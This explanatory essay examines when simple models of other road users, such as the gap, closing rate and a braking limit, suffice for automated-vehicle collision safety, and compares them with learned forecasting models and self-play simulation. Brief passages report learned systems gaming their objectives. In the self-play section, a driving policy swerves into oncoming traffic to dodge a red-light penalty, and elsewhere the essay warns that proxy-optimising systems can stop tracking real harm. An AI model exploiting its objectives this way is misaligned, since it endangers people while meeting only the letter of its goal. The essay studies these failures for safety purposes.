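# Simple models of other road users for collision safety in automated driving

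## What makes a simple model of another road user sufficient for safety?

To avoid hitting other road users, an automated vehicle needs a model of how they may move over the next few seconds. Some of these models are large neural networks trained on recorded traffic. Others, known as reduced models, consist of a few equations and a limit on how hard a car can brake. Reduced models leave out nearly everything about the driver, but for some safety purposes those details aren't needed. The simplest traffic situation, one car following another, is enough to show when this is true.

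The ego vehicle is the automated vehicle whose safety is being assessed. Other road users are the cars, cyclists, pedestrians and other moving parties it does not control. A state variable is a quantity that a model tracks over time, such as position or speed, and the dynamics are the rules for how the state variables change.

### From seventy quantities to three

When the ego vehicle is following another car on a motorway, a full description of the car ahead would include its position (two coordinates), heading, speed and acceleration, as well as whether its driver is watching the road and what the driver intends to do next. That is seven quantities per car, or seventy for ten nearby cars, and no sensor measures attention or intention directly.

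The easiest way to simplify the model is to reduce the number of neighbours it considers at once. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Under these rules, the ego vehicle calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each neighbour and obeys the lowest. This also satisfies the other limits, so the calculation never has to treat the cars jointly. The method works because the rules don't require a car to speed up when another approaches quickly from behind. If they did, the ego vehicle could have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another, and obeying the lowest limit would no longer be enough.

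Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replace map coordinates with a position along the lane and a position across it, which turns a bend into a straight strip. They measure the position across the lane in lane widths, so the lane's edges always lie at −1/2 and +1/2. On a single-lane road where nobody moves sideways, heading and the position across the lane can be ignored, leaving one position per car. A rear-end collision then depends only on the gap, the distance from the front bumper of the ego vehicle to the rear bumper of the car ahead.

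The driver may be distracted, angry or looking for her exit, but this affects the gap only through her car's acceleration. The model can therefore replace her with a limit, assuming only that her car never slows by more than *b* metres per second squared. It can also leave out her car's present acceleration, because she can switch from throttle to hard braking in a fraction of a second and the limit already allows for that.

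What is left is the gap *g*, the ego vehicle's speed *v_ego* and the other car's speed *v_front*, with these dynamics:

dg/dt = v_front − v_ego

dv_ego/dt = a_ego

dv_front/dt = a_front, where a_front ≥ −b

The ego vehicle sets its acceleration a_ego, the other driver sets a_front within the limit, and neither car reverses. Suppose the gap is 40 m, the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 25 m/s. The gap shrinks at 5 m/s, so 30 m remain after two seconds at steady speeds. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² over those two seconds and the ego vehicle does nothing, only 18 m remain. The model needs both speeds, not just their difference, because each car's stopping distance grows with the square of its own speed.

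### Two meanings of "sufficient"

One can call a model of another road user sufficient in a strong sense if an ego vehicle that is safe in the model is also safe on the road. Reachable sets make this precise. A system's reachable set at a given time contains every state it could be in, given all the behaviour that the model or the world allows. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a model "reachset-conformant" if its reachable set contains the real system's reachable set at every time step, for all admissible starting states and inputs. They trace the idea to work by Althoff and Dolan in 2012. Such a model is sufficient because if no state in its reachable set is a collision, then no state in the real system's set is one either.

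*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes containing every real behaviour in the model as both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to reality. It is necessary for safety properties in general because a model that omits even one real behaviour will wrongly rule out a danger that only this behaviour leads to. A single property requires less of the model. For example, a model that tracks only the gap to the vehicle ahead can ignore anything its driver does that doesn't affect the gap, such as humming.

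Traffic engineers often use a weaker, statistical standard, by which a measure is sufficient if its dangerous values correlate with crashes. Because crashes are rare, they study near-misses, or conflicts, through surrogate safety measures such as time-to-collision, the time to contact if neither car changes speed. *HERMES* (2026) states the premise in a review of such measures: conflicts and crashes share related failure mechanisms, but conflicts occur more often.

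Near misses are only loosely linked to crashes. In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out that many encounters with a time-to-collision under 1.5 seconds end safely, and that the correlation between near-miss counts and crash counts varies with the context, the threshold and the study design. They accept near-miss measures for ranking encounters by severity but reject them for estimating absolute risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a similar doubt about counting how often a safety driver had to take over, because the relation between "almost an accident" and an accident probably doesn't hold in the difficult rare cases.

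A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Someone who drives 10 m behind a lorry at motorway speed is unsafe in the strong sense, because they would crash if the lorry stopped hard, yet most such journeys end without a crash. Conversely, a number that tracks crash counts well across a hundred junctions does not guarantee the safety of the next car to arrive at any of them. Correlation also becomes less reliable once a vehicle acts on the number. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, warn that a proxy which tracks harm in normal situations may stop tracking it when a system optimises the proxy. For example, a car that only kept its time-to-collision high could drive two metres behind a lorry at the same speed, because its time-to-collision would be infinite.

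### The argument for the strong sense

For the strong sense to hold, three things have to be true:

1. Every real collision shows up as a collision in the reduced variables. In car following, the cars touch only if the gap reaches zero.
2. The model permits every behaviour that the real road user can show. Such a model is an over-approximation: it usually permits more than that.
3. The ego vehicle has a fallback manoeuvre, usually braking, that depends only on what the ego vehicle measures.

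Suppose the ego vehicle starts in a state from which the fallback keeps the gap open against every behaviour in the model. Before each new action, it checks that the fallback will still work afterwards, and if the check fails, it takes the fallback at once. It therefore cannot hit the car ahead as long as that car moves only in ways the model permits, because every action the ego vehicle takes keeps the gap above zero for all such motions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove their version of this result by induction over time, from one non-dangerous moment to the next. *SanDRA* (2025), a design in which a language model makes the driving decisions, uses the same structure. The vehicle computes fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel that can always bring it to a state that stays safe indefinitely. The guarantee covers all behaviour of others that fits the assumed traffic rules and modelling assumptions.

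In car following, checking the hardest braking by the car ahead is enough to cover every permitted motion. If the driver ahead never brakes harder than *b*, her car will always be at least as far along the road as if she had braked at *b* from the start. A gap large enough to prevent a collision when she brakes at *b* from the start is therefore large enough for any other permitted motion.

For example, suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the model limits the car ahead to 6 m/s² of braking. If the car ahead brakes at that limit, it stops in 75 m. The ego vehicle takes half a second to react and then also brakes at 6 m/s², so it covers 15 m while reacting and 75 m while braking. Any gap above 15 m is therefore enough. With a gap of 20 m, the cars stop 5 m apart.

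The argument rules out only accidents in which the ego vehicle runs into the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no wider guarantee is possible, because a car surrounded by others on a busy highway can do nothing to stop them from hitting it.

### How each condition fails

The car ahead in the example may have better brakes than the model allows. If it slows at 9 m/s², it stops in 50 m. The ego vehicle, which starts 20 m behind and still brakes at 6 m/s², hits it about 2.9 seconds after the braking begins, with a closing rate of roughly 11.6 m/s, or 42 km/h. The model's arithmetic was right, but its assumed braking limit was too low. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the rear car cannot know the front car's exact braking ability, and that their proof no longer holds if the front car exceeds the assumed limit. A higher limit covers harder braking but requires a larger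 gap. With no limit, the ego vehicle must treat every car ahead as if it stood still, and the required gap in the example rises from 15 m to 90 m.

A failure of this kind led to a robotaxi crash in San Francisco on March 23, 2023. Cruise, the operator, described it in a safety defect report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). An articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a joint, pulled out in front of a Cruise car, and its rear section blocked the car's view of the front section. The bus then slowed. Cruise's software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* puts the impact at about 10 mph and calls the bus's behaviour reasonable and predictable. A simpler model, based on the gap to the visible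 rear end and an ordinary limit on how hard a bus can brake, would probably have done better because it allows for the bus stopping.

Two cars from Waymo, another robotaxi company, made contact with the same pickup truck in Phoenix on December 11, 2023, several minutes apart. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane, and the software may have wrongly predicted its motion. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covers a crash in Las Vegas between an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi and a passenger car. It lists as the cause that above 40 mph the robotaxi might make "an inaccurately confident prediction" of the other vehicle's behaviour. Both reports describe faulty predictions, so they do not test worst-case models with fixed limits, but they show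 that a vehicle can collide with another when it has not prepared for how the other actually moves.

It is often unclear what a safety system will do after such a breach. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) examines shields, components that check a driving system's actions and replace those they cannot show to be safe. It notes that the behaviour of its own shields is undefined once something happens that the model does not allow. In its driving-simulator experiments, a conservative model that matched reality most of the time was still good enough to enforce the safety rule. This evidence comes only from simulation, and measurements cannot prove that a model is sufficient on real roads either. A finite set of recordings can show that a model covers the recorded motions, but not that it covers every possible motion. Lützow and colleagues therefore claim only a statistical guarantee for the models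 they calibrate from data.

Violations of the requirement that collisions show up in the reduced variables are harder to notice. Suppose the gap to the car ahead stays at 40 m while a van in the next lane, one metre to the side, drifts towards the ego vehicle at 0.5 m/s. Two seconds later the van scrapes the ego vehicle's door, and the gap along the lane is still 40 m. No braking limit, however cautious, fixes this, because the model has no variable for the lateral distance between vehicles.

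A fallback fails when it depends on something that the ego vehicle has not measured. Merging into a tight space depends on whether the other driver intends to make room. Braking depends on the road surface. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², the stopping distance from 30 m/s is 225 m instead of 75 m. Pulling out of traffic depends on nobody lying in the way. On October 2, 2023, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the immediate path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then attempted to pull over. NHTSA quotes Cruise's explanation that the vehicle could respond this way after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, when it should have stayed where it was.

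### World models that need not be complete

Dalrymple and colleagues generalise the argument from cars to AI systems of all kinds under the name "guaranteed safe AI". A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. They state that the world model need not be "complete". How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, and its predictions need not be precise.

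Instead of a complete model, they ask for one that includes all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and that over-approximates them conservatively where feasible. They formally define the model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. In car following, the state is the gap and the two speeds, the action is the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the set contains one outcome for each acceleration the driver ahead may choose. The specification is that the gap stays above zero, and the verifier can simply compare stopping distances.

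People are hard to represent in any world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check every one. The braking limit defines such a set for the driver ahead. They also give a formal test, "sound abstraction", for whether a model can leave out detail. Reducing the real world's next state to the model's variables must give one of the outcomes the model allows from the reduced current state.

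Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world may be too complex to model adequately by arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least writes them down. They add that the guarantee can include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, the probability that an hour of driving is safe is at least 99.64%, which leaves up to 0.36% uncovered. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most breaches of a model would hurt nobody, but a braking limit clearly has to hold very reliably before a proof built on it is worth much.

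For this reason, the framework's sketch of an automated vehicle includes monitors that check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold. It also includes a backup system that makes weaker assumptions and maintains a smaller core of safety rules, because switching off the controller of a moving car would not be safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper and reports no trial of the design, but the earlier example suggests when it could prevent a crash. If a monitor detects within the half-second of reaction time that the car ahead is braking at 9 m/s², and the ego vehicle can then also brake at 9 m/s², both cars stop with 5 m between them. If the ego vehicle's tyres can manage only 6 m/s², the monitor detects the broken assumption too late for the vehicle to avoid the crash.

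## Why not learn how other road users really behave?

An ego vehicle that relies on a braking limit leaves the same room behind a careful driver as behind a reckless one. A model that had learned how people really drive could estimate the probability of each thing the driver ahead might do, so the ego vehicle could be more cautious only when it needs to be. Companies have recorded millions of miles of traffic, and neural networks trained on such recordings now predict ordinary driving well. The rare behaviour that causes crashes is much harder to predict, partly because of how people act and partly because of statistics.

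### Eight neighbours, 43 million futures

Suppose eight road users surround the ego vehicle, and each can keep going, brake or change lane. Together they can act in 3^8 = 6,561 ways. If all eight choose again a second later, there are 6,561², or about 43 million, possible sequences. A ninth road user would raise that to about 387 million.

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the term "curse of dimensionality" for this kind of growth. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give a standard formula for it. If we know only a limit on how steeply a function of d variables changes, approximating it to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations on a grid. For an error of 0.1, that is about a thousand evaluations with three variables and ten billion with ten. The work needed for worst-case safety calculations on a grid grows in the same way.

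Learned models get round the problem by never listing the combinations. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a study from Waymo, treat traffic much as a language model treats text. They cut each road user's future path into short steps from a fixed vocabulary of movements, and a network gives a probability for every possible next step. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the joint one:

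p(a¹, …, a⁸ | past) = p(a¹ | past) × … × p(a⁸ | past)

Here a¹ is road user 1's next step, and "past" covers the road, the traffic lights and the recent movements of everyone in the scene. In the three-option example, the network outputs 24 numbers per decision instead of 6,561. This reduction relies on the assumption that, given the past, road users choose each step independently of one another. They can still react to each other at the next step, half a second later.

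Baniodeh and colleagues make a forecast by drawing 64 random futures from the model and condensing them into 12 typical paths per road user. This works for common behaviour, but a future with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear among 64 samples.

### Hidden intentions

Two cars approach a junction in the same lane position and at the same speed. One driver is about to turn across the ego vehicle's path, and the other will go straight. Until one of them acts, the ego vehicle may be unable to tell which car will turn.

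This causes trouble for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward. Most of its algorithms make the Markov assumption, which is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the system's own action. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, point out that the ego vehicle's motion satisfies this assumption but the behaviour of other road users may not. Two possible remedies are to add hidden states that the vehicle can only infer, or to treat traffic as a game between players. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect both to lead to impractical algorithms, and use a learning method that works without the assumption.

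Imitating human drivers also avoids the assumption, but a rule that maps each situation to one action can't fit their behavior closely, because different drivers, and even the same driver on different days, act differently in the same situation. Small errors then accumulate as the car drives.

A network that outputs probabilities handles hidden intentions better, because it can assign 70% to "straight on" and 30% to "turn". These probabilities help in planning a smooth drive, but they don't determine what the ego vehicle may safely do, since it must still avoid a collision if the other road user turns.

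### People react to the ego vehicle

The simplest way to test a driving system against recorded traffic is to replay the recording and let the system drive the ego vehicle. The other cars then repeat their recorded movements, whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle brakes where it kept going in the recording, the car behind drives into it.

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested replay on 2,636 scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset of more than 1,000 hours of driving. They gave the ego vehicle a feasible path that differed from the recorded one in speed, direction or position on the road, while the other vehicles kept repeating their recorded movements. At least one of them collided with the ego vehicle in 83% of the scenes, and the time-to-collision fell below half a second in 98%. The scenes and paths were chosen so that the other vehicles would need to react,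 so these figures don't give the failure rate of replay in general. But they do show that a recording leaves out how other drivers would have responded if the ego vehicle had moved differently.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on driving rules, argue that validating a simulator with learned, reactive drivers for one driving policy does not validate it for another. Suppose that a simulator predicts the accident probability of policy A to within one in a billion. Engineers then switch to policy B, which with a probability of one in a hundred million does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. Policy A never did this, so the simulator may not include a realistic human response to it. The simulator can then miss a risk ten times its error margin, even though its validation for policy A was correct.

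They conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy itself. Their example proves that such a failure is possible, but doesn't show how often one would occur. The argument would not apply to a simulator that was accurate for every policy the engineers might try, but showing that a simulator is this accurate would take evidence about how people respond to actions that no car has yet taken. A braking limit, by contrast, remains usable when the policy changes, because it assumes only that the driver ahead will stay within the limit when she responds to the ego vehicle.

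### Thirty million miles, or thirty billion

Dangerous events are also rare, which makes both learning and testing slow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the testing problem as a lemma. If an event has a probability p below 0.1 in each independent trial, the probability of never seeing it in 1/p trials is at least e^−2, or about 13.5%. This is because the probability of no event in m trials is (1 − p)^m, and 1 − p is at least e^(−2p) for p below 0.1, so setting m = 1/p gives the bound.

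For very small p, the true value is close to e^−1, or 37%. So a car that causes a fatal crash once in a million hours on average has a 37% chance of finishing a million test hours without one, which would give it the same record as a car that never crashes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that, at 30 mph, the million hours in which human drivers have about one fatal accident come to 30 million miles. They believe society will demand machines a thousand times safer than people. That target, which they take from airbags and aviation, raises the figure to 30 billion miles. If engineers then change a single line of the planning code, the count starts again, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. Miles on empty roads also add to the total but test very little.

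The argument comes from researchers at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and automated driving systems, and they use it to recommend the rule-based method proposed in the same paper. Their affiliation doesn't affect the arithmetic, and the lower figure is, if anything, an underestimate. To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, one needs about three million hours without a fatal crash, because e^−3 is about 5%. At 30 mph that is 90 million miles. The figure of 30 billion depends on the demand for a thousandfold improvement, which is a judgement about society. The rule that testing must restart after each software change is also severe, since it discards the miles driven by an earlier version that differs in one harmless line.

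### The curse of rarity

Learning is also slow because the events that matter are rare, so most of the available data contain almost no information about them. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity."

The problem of rarity differs from the curse of dimensionality, which comes from having many variables. Rarity is a problem even with a single yes-or-no variable, such as whether the driver ahead will brake at more than 9 m/s² in the next second. If the answer is yes once in a million seconds, 278 hours of recordings contain one example on average. Deep learning has done much to ease the curse of dimensionality, for instance by compressing an image of 50,000 pixels into a short code, but compression can't supply examples that nobody recorded.

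Liu and Feng make the point precisely for neural networks. A network learns in small steps, and each step needs a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters. Training estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of samples. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the samples are critical, and that the contributions of all the others average out to zero, although a single one may be large. One can then average over everything, or count only the critical samples and set the rest to zero. Both methods give the right gradient on average, but their variances differ:

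variance (all samples) ≥ (1/ρ) × variance (critical samples only)

If one sample in a million is critical, ordinary training has at least a million times the variance and needs at least a million times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. This result depends on assuming that normal samples produce gradients as large, on average, as critical ones. Liu and Feng defend this assumption mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. Once a network has learned to handle ordinary driving, its gradients on normal samples should shrink, which should reduce both the extra variance and the number of extra samples needed.

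The two curses also make each other worse. Importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events, simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for this. The variance of its estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most tests that use it cover short scenes with few road users.

Tiny errors therefore matter when predicting behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous swerve a probability of one in 100,000 when the true probability is one in a million, it is wrong by only 0.0009 percentage points but overstates the danger tenfold. An ego vehicle that relies on this model will be too cautious, while an equally small underestimate would leave the vehicle unprepared.

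Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show in the 2016 paper that the penalty for an accident with probability p must exceed 1/p, or the expected penalty would be smaller than the reward of about 1 for a smooth overtaking manoeuvre. With p at one in a million and a penalty of two million, the variance of the reward is about four million, and the signal from ordinary driving disappears in the noise. They therefore use learning only for the part of driving that concerns comfort and leave safety to fixed constraints.

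Liu and Feng suggest training only on critical events, though they admit that these are difficult to identify. The network needs near-misses as well as crashes, because it learns from the contrast between them. Even in a recorded crash, the minutes before anything went wrong may carry no information.

### What Waymo's models learned

Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that learned models of behaviour were still far less accurate than safety requires. The Waymo study is the best evidence of how much such models can improve with more data and computing power.

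Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving, all by human safety drivers, in places such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using seven amounts of computation, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. Each model uses five seconds of history to jointly forecast the motion of eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

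The models were scored by their loss, which is high when a model gave a low probability to what the road users then did. The lowest loss at each level of computing effort followed a power law, so every doubling of effort cut the loss by about the same percentage. Predictions improved for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but at different rates. Using ten times the computing effort well means making the model about 4.3 times larger and training it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

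The points bent slightly away from a pure power law, and adding a constant floor gave a clearly better fit:

L(C) = a·C^b + L∞

Here C is the computing effort, b is negative, and L∞ is the loss that no amount of computing would remove. Baniodeh and colleagues don't know what causes this remaining loss. It may come from the true unpredictability of people, the limited dataset, or details that the car's sensors pass on incompletely.

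Forecasting a recording is an open-loop test, because nothing the model does affects what happens next. The team also ran closed-loop tests, where the model's actions change how the scene unfolds. They briefly trained each model further as a driver, then tested it in 30-second simulated scenes with a mix of replayed traffic and simulated drivers that had learned by imitation. The number of failed scenes also fell roughly as a power law. This went against several earlier studies in which good forecasters were poor drivers. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the difference to having changed only the scale of one simple architecture, while the earlier studies compared models that differed in many ways at once.

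Other reviews are less encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) finds that open-loop distance errors correlate poorly with closed-loop quality. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test on 28 kinds of safety-critical events, in which the best of 20 learned driving policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. These results can all be true, because making one design larger may improve both its open-loop and closed-loop results even if open-loop scores are a bad way to choose between designs.

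In the closed-loop evaluation, a scene counted as failed if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The total number of failures therefore measures resemblance to human driving, and it could fall without any drop in collisions.

The dataset is also too small for learning how fatal crashes happen. At one fatal crash per million hours, the expected number in 447,000 hours is about 0.45, and the chance of there being none is 64%. By mileage, the expected number is only 0.06, since Liu and Feng put the human rate at about one fatality per hundred million miles and the dataset covers 5.6 million. The cars also recorded the traffic around them, so the true exposure is larger, but counting all eight modelled road users as if each were a driver would still raise 0.45 to only about 3.6. The recordings must, however, contain far more hard braking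 and near-misses than fatal crashes.

### Simulated traffic in 2026

If recordings contain too few dangerous moments, a simulator might produce more. Researchers have recently tried this with learned models of how traffic moves, networks that generate simulated camera images, and driving policies trained against copies of themselves.

Learned traffic models are usually compared on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark that scores how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Zhang and colleagues object that the model under test controls the ego vehicle as well as everyone else, so it can plan the others' movements around what the ego vehicle will do and keep them clear of it. In real use, a separate system drives the ego vehicle and may do something the model did not predict. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the benchmark's realism score as the reward for further training, so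 a better score does not show how well the model handles such unexpected behaviour. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a second test that counts collisions, departures from the road and broken traffic rules among all moving road users. This test is more relevant to safety, though traffic with none of these events would also be unrealistic.

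Driving world models generate camera images of the next few seconds from the images so far and the ego vehicle's planned motion. They are learned networks, unlike the hand-written world models in guaranteed safe AI. *ZYT-World* (2026) generates views for seven cameras in real time, so that a driving system can react frame by frame. Xiaomi says in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) that it tests its own driving software inside such a model, which generates 45-second videos from seven viewpoints. However, its comparison with rival models on public data relies on measures of image and video quality, and other vehicles can look realistic even if they don't react to the ego vehicle. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) uses a world model to test driving policies on 90 events, in which the other road users follow their recorded paths. Each simulation starts 1.2 seconds before the event, so they would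 have had little time to react anyway.

Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, looked for faults in the output of six video-generating models, five of which they tested on driving scenes. They found a car that appeared out of the back of a truck and another that abruptly changed direction. None of the six models averaged more than 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 4. Other AI models did the scoring, which the researchers regard as less reliable than human judgement. The tested models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

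Self-play needs hardly any recordings of human driving. Many copies of one policy drive in the same simulated streets and learn from their collisions, which are frequent at first. The best-known result comes from a simulator called Gigaflow, whose policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their two models, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, scored about 30 out of 100 on a standard set of simulated routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The larger model, a transformer, was in collisions about as rarely as Gigaflow and lost most of its points for other reasons.

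Some of those losses show what self-play leaves out. In training, the policy was penalized for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only its own lane. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected, the policy had swerved into the oncoming lane to avoid the penalty. It also had no incentive to stop at stop signs, and usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play can produce "alien driving conventions" that work among copies of a policy but not among people. They correct for this with 30 minutes of human driving data, and the resulting policies coordinate well with recorded human paths that were not used in training.

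In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) extended self-play to policies that drive from camera images. In a realistic simulator, their policy scored 38.5 on average, against 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate people. In the hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a collision, it scored 21.6 against the imitator's 32.5. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to the imitator's tendency to drive fast, which lets it outrun its attackers, and they note that it collided at 5.3 m/s on average, against 1.95 m/s for their own policy. Self-play also showed no clear advantage in *DriveZero* (2026), where a policy trained with up to ten copies of itself did about as well as one trained alone among replayed and rule-based traffic.

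Self-play gives a policy plenty of practice in dangerous situations, which addresses part of the curse of rarity, but it provides much less information about how people behave. Sisask and colleagues deliberately give some simulated drivers almost no penalty for collisions so that the traffic includes reckless drivers, but that setting, not a count on real roads, determines how many there are. Rowe and colleagues replay the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, and *TerraTransfer* (2026) places them in the scene by a fixed procedure, so they don't even learn to react in either system.

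### Three senses of "intractable"

When people call the behaviour of other road users intractable, they may mean any of three claims, and the evidence treats them very differently.

The Waymo study contradicts the claim that average behaviour is too complex to learn. Its forecasts improved steadily with scale for every type of road user, even though there are too many combinations of circumstances to list. The error may never fall below some minimum, but nobody has shown that this minimum is too high for ordinary driving.

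Another argument is that rare, dangerous behaviour cannot be learned from logs. This is well supported for fatal crashes and datasets of today's size, since even half a million hours of driving may contain none. The argument weakens as datasets grow. A log a thousand times larger would hold about 450 fatal crashes, although these would be spread over many causes, and near-misses are more frequent than fatal crashes. Self-play and simulation can give the ego vehicle more practice, but they don't show how often real people behave dangerously.

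The last objection to a learned model is that it cannot be verified. The sampling lemma supports this only for test driving, when the target is one fatal accident in a billion hours. Under the argument about policies A and B, a successful check in simulation may not carry over to the next version of the software. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that predictive accuracy alone doesn't ensure safety, because a planner may seek out exactly those actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. These points don't show that every method of verification is impossible. They don't address mathematical proofs about a network, and a safety filter can make some of those proofs unnecessary by checking the learned driver's actions instead of its predictions.

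The sampling lemma applies to reduced models too, since test driving can't confirm a braking limit to one in a billion. But the limit is a single number, and engineers can support it with what they know about tyres and brakes as well as recordings.

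## When are distance and closing rate enough?

The reduced model of car following has three state variables (the gap and the two speeds) and a limit on how hard the driver ahead can brake. Many warning systems and traffic studies estimate danger from only the gap and the closing rate, both of which a radar can measure directly. Whether these two numbers are enough depends mostly on what the car ahead does in the next few seconds.

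### Time-to-collision and required deceleration

Call the gap g and the closing rate r. If neither car changes speed, the gap after t seconds is g − r·t, which reaches zero at

time-to-collision = g / r

A 20 m gap that closes at 5 m/s gives a time-to-collision of 4 s. If the gap is constant or growing, analysts treat the time-to-collision as infinite or undefined. Researchers usually credit the measure to Hayward, who published it in 1972 as a way to identify near-misses. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) derives it by assuming that both vehicles keep the same speed and direction on a straight lane.

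A related question is how hard the ego vehicle has to brake. Suppose the car ahead holds its speed and the ego vehicle brakes at a constant rate a. The closing rate then falls evenly from r to zero, which takes r/a seconds. Its average over that time is r/2, so the gap shrinks by r²/(2a). Setting this equal to g gives the gentlest constant braking that avoids contact:

required deceleration = r² / (2g)

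The 20 m gap closing at 5 m/s requires a deceleration of 0.625 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. The required deceleration equals the closing rate r divided by twice the time-to-collision, so the same time-to-collision can require very different braking. At 1.5 s, a closing rate of 5 m/s requires 1.7 m/s², while 30 m/s requires 10 m/s², about the limit for good tyres on dry asphalt.

The traffic literature uses "deceleration rate to avoid a crash" for two versions of this number. *HERMES* defines it as the minimum deceleration that averts a collision, which is the formula above. *PRISMA* (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for deriving new safety measures, describes it as the speed difference divided by the closing time. If the closing time is the time-to-collision, this equals r²/g, which is twice as large because it ignores that the ego vehicle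 closes the gap more slowly as it brakes. Anyone who borrows a threshold from another study therefore has to check which formula it belongs to.

Drivers may be able to see time-to-collision without knowing an obstacle's size, distance or speed. The psychologist David Lee proposed in 1976 that they get it from how fast the obstacle's image expands. A car of width W at a distance g fills an angle of about W/g in the driver's view, and at a closing rate r this angle grows at a rate of W·r/g². Dividing the angle by its growth rate cancels the width and gives g/r, the time-to-collision. For example, a car 1.8 m wide and 20 m away fills 0.09 radians. At a closing rate of 5 m/s the angle grows by 0.0225 radians per second, and 0.09 divided by 0.0225 is 4 s.

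Lee's account also covers braking. Without braking, time-to-collision falls by one second every second. If the driver brakes at exactly the required deceleration, it falls by half a second every second. A driver who sees it falling faster than that has to brake harder.

### Obstacles that stand still or keep their speed

If a broken-down car blocks the lane, the gap and the closing rate are enough, because the car is already stationary and no assumption about its braking is needed. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches at 20 m/s from 50 m away, so that its time-to-collision is 2.5 s and its required deceleration is 4 m/s². If it takes one second to react, 30 m remain and the required deceleration rises to 6.7 m/s². An ego vehicle that can brake at only 6 m/s² will hit the car at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h.

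The two numbers are also enough when the obstacle moves at a constant speed, because only relative motion matters. Allowing for a reaction time ρ, during which the closing rate doesn't change, the ego vehicle needs a gap of

r·ρ + r² / (2a)

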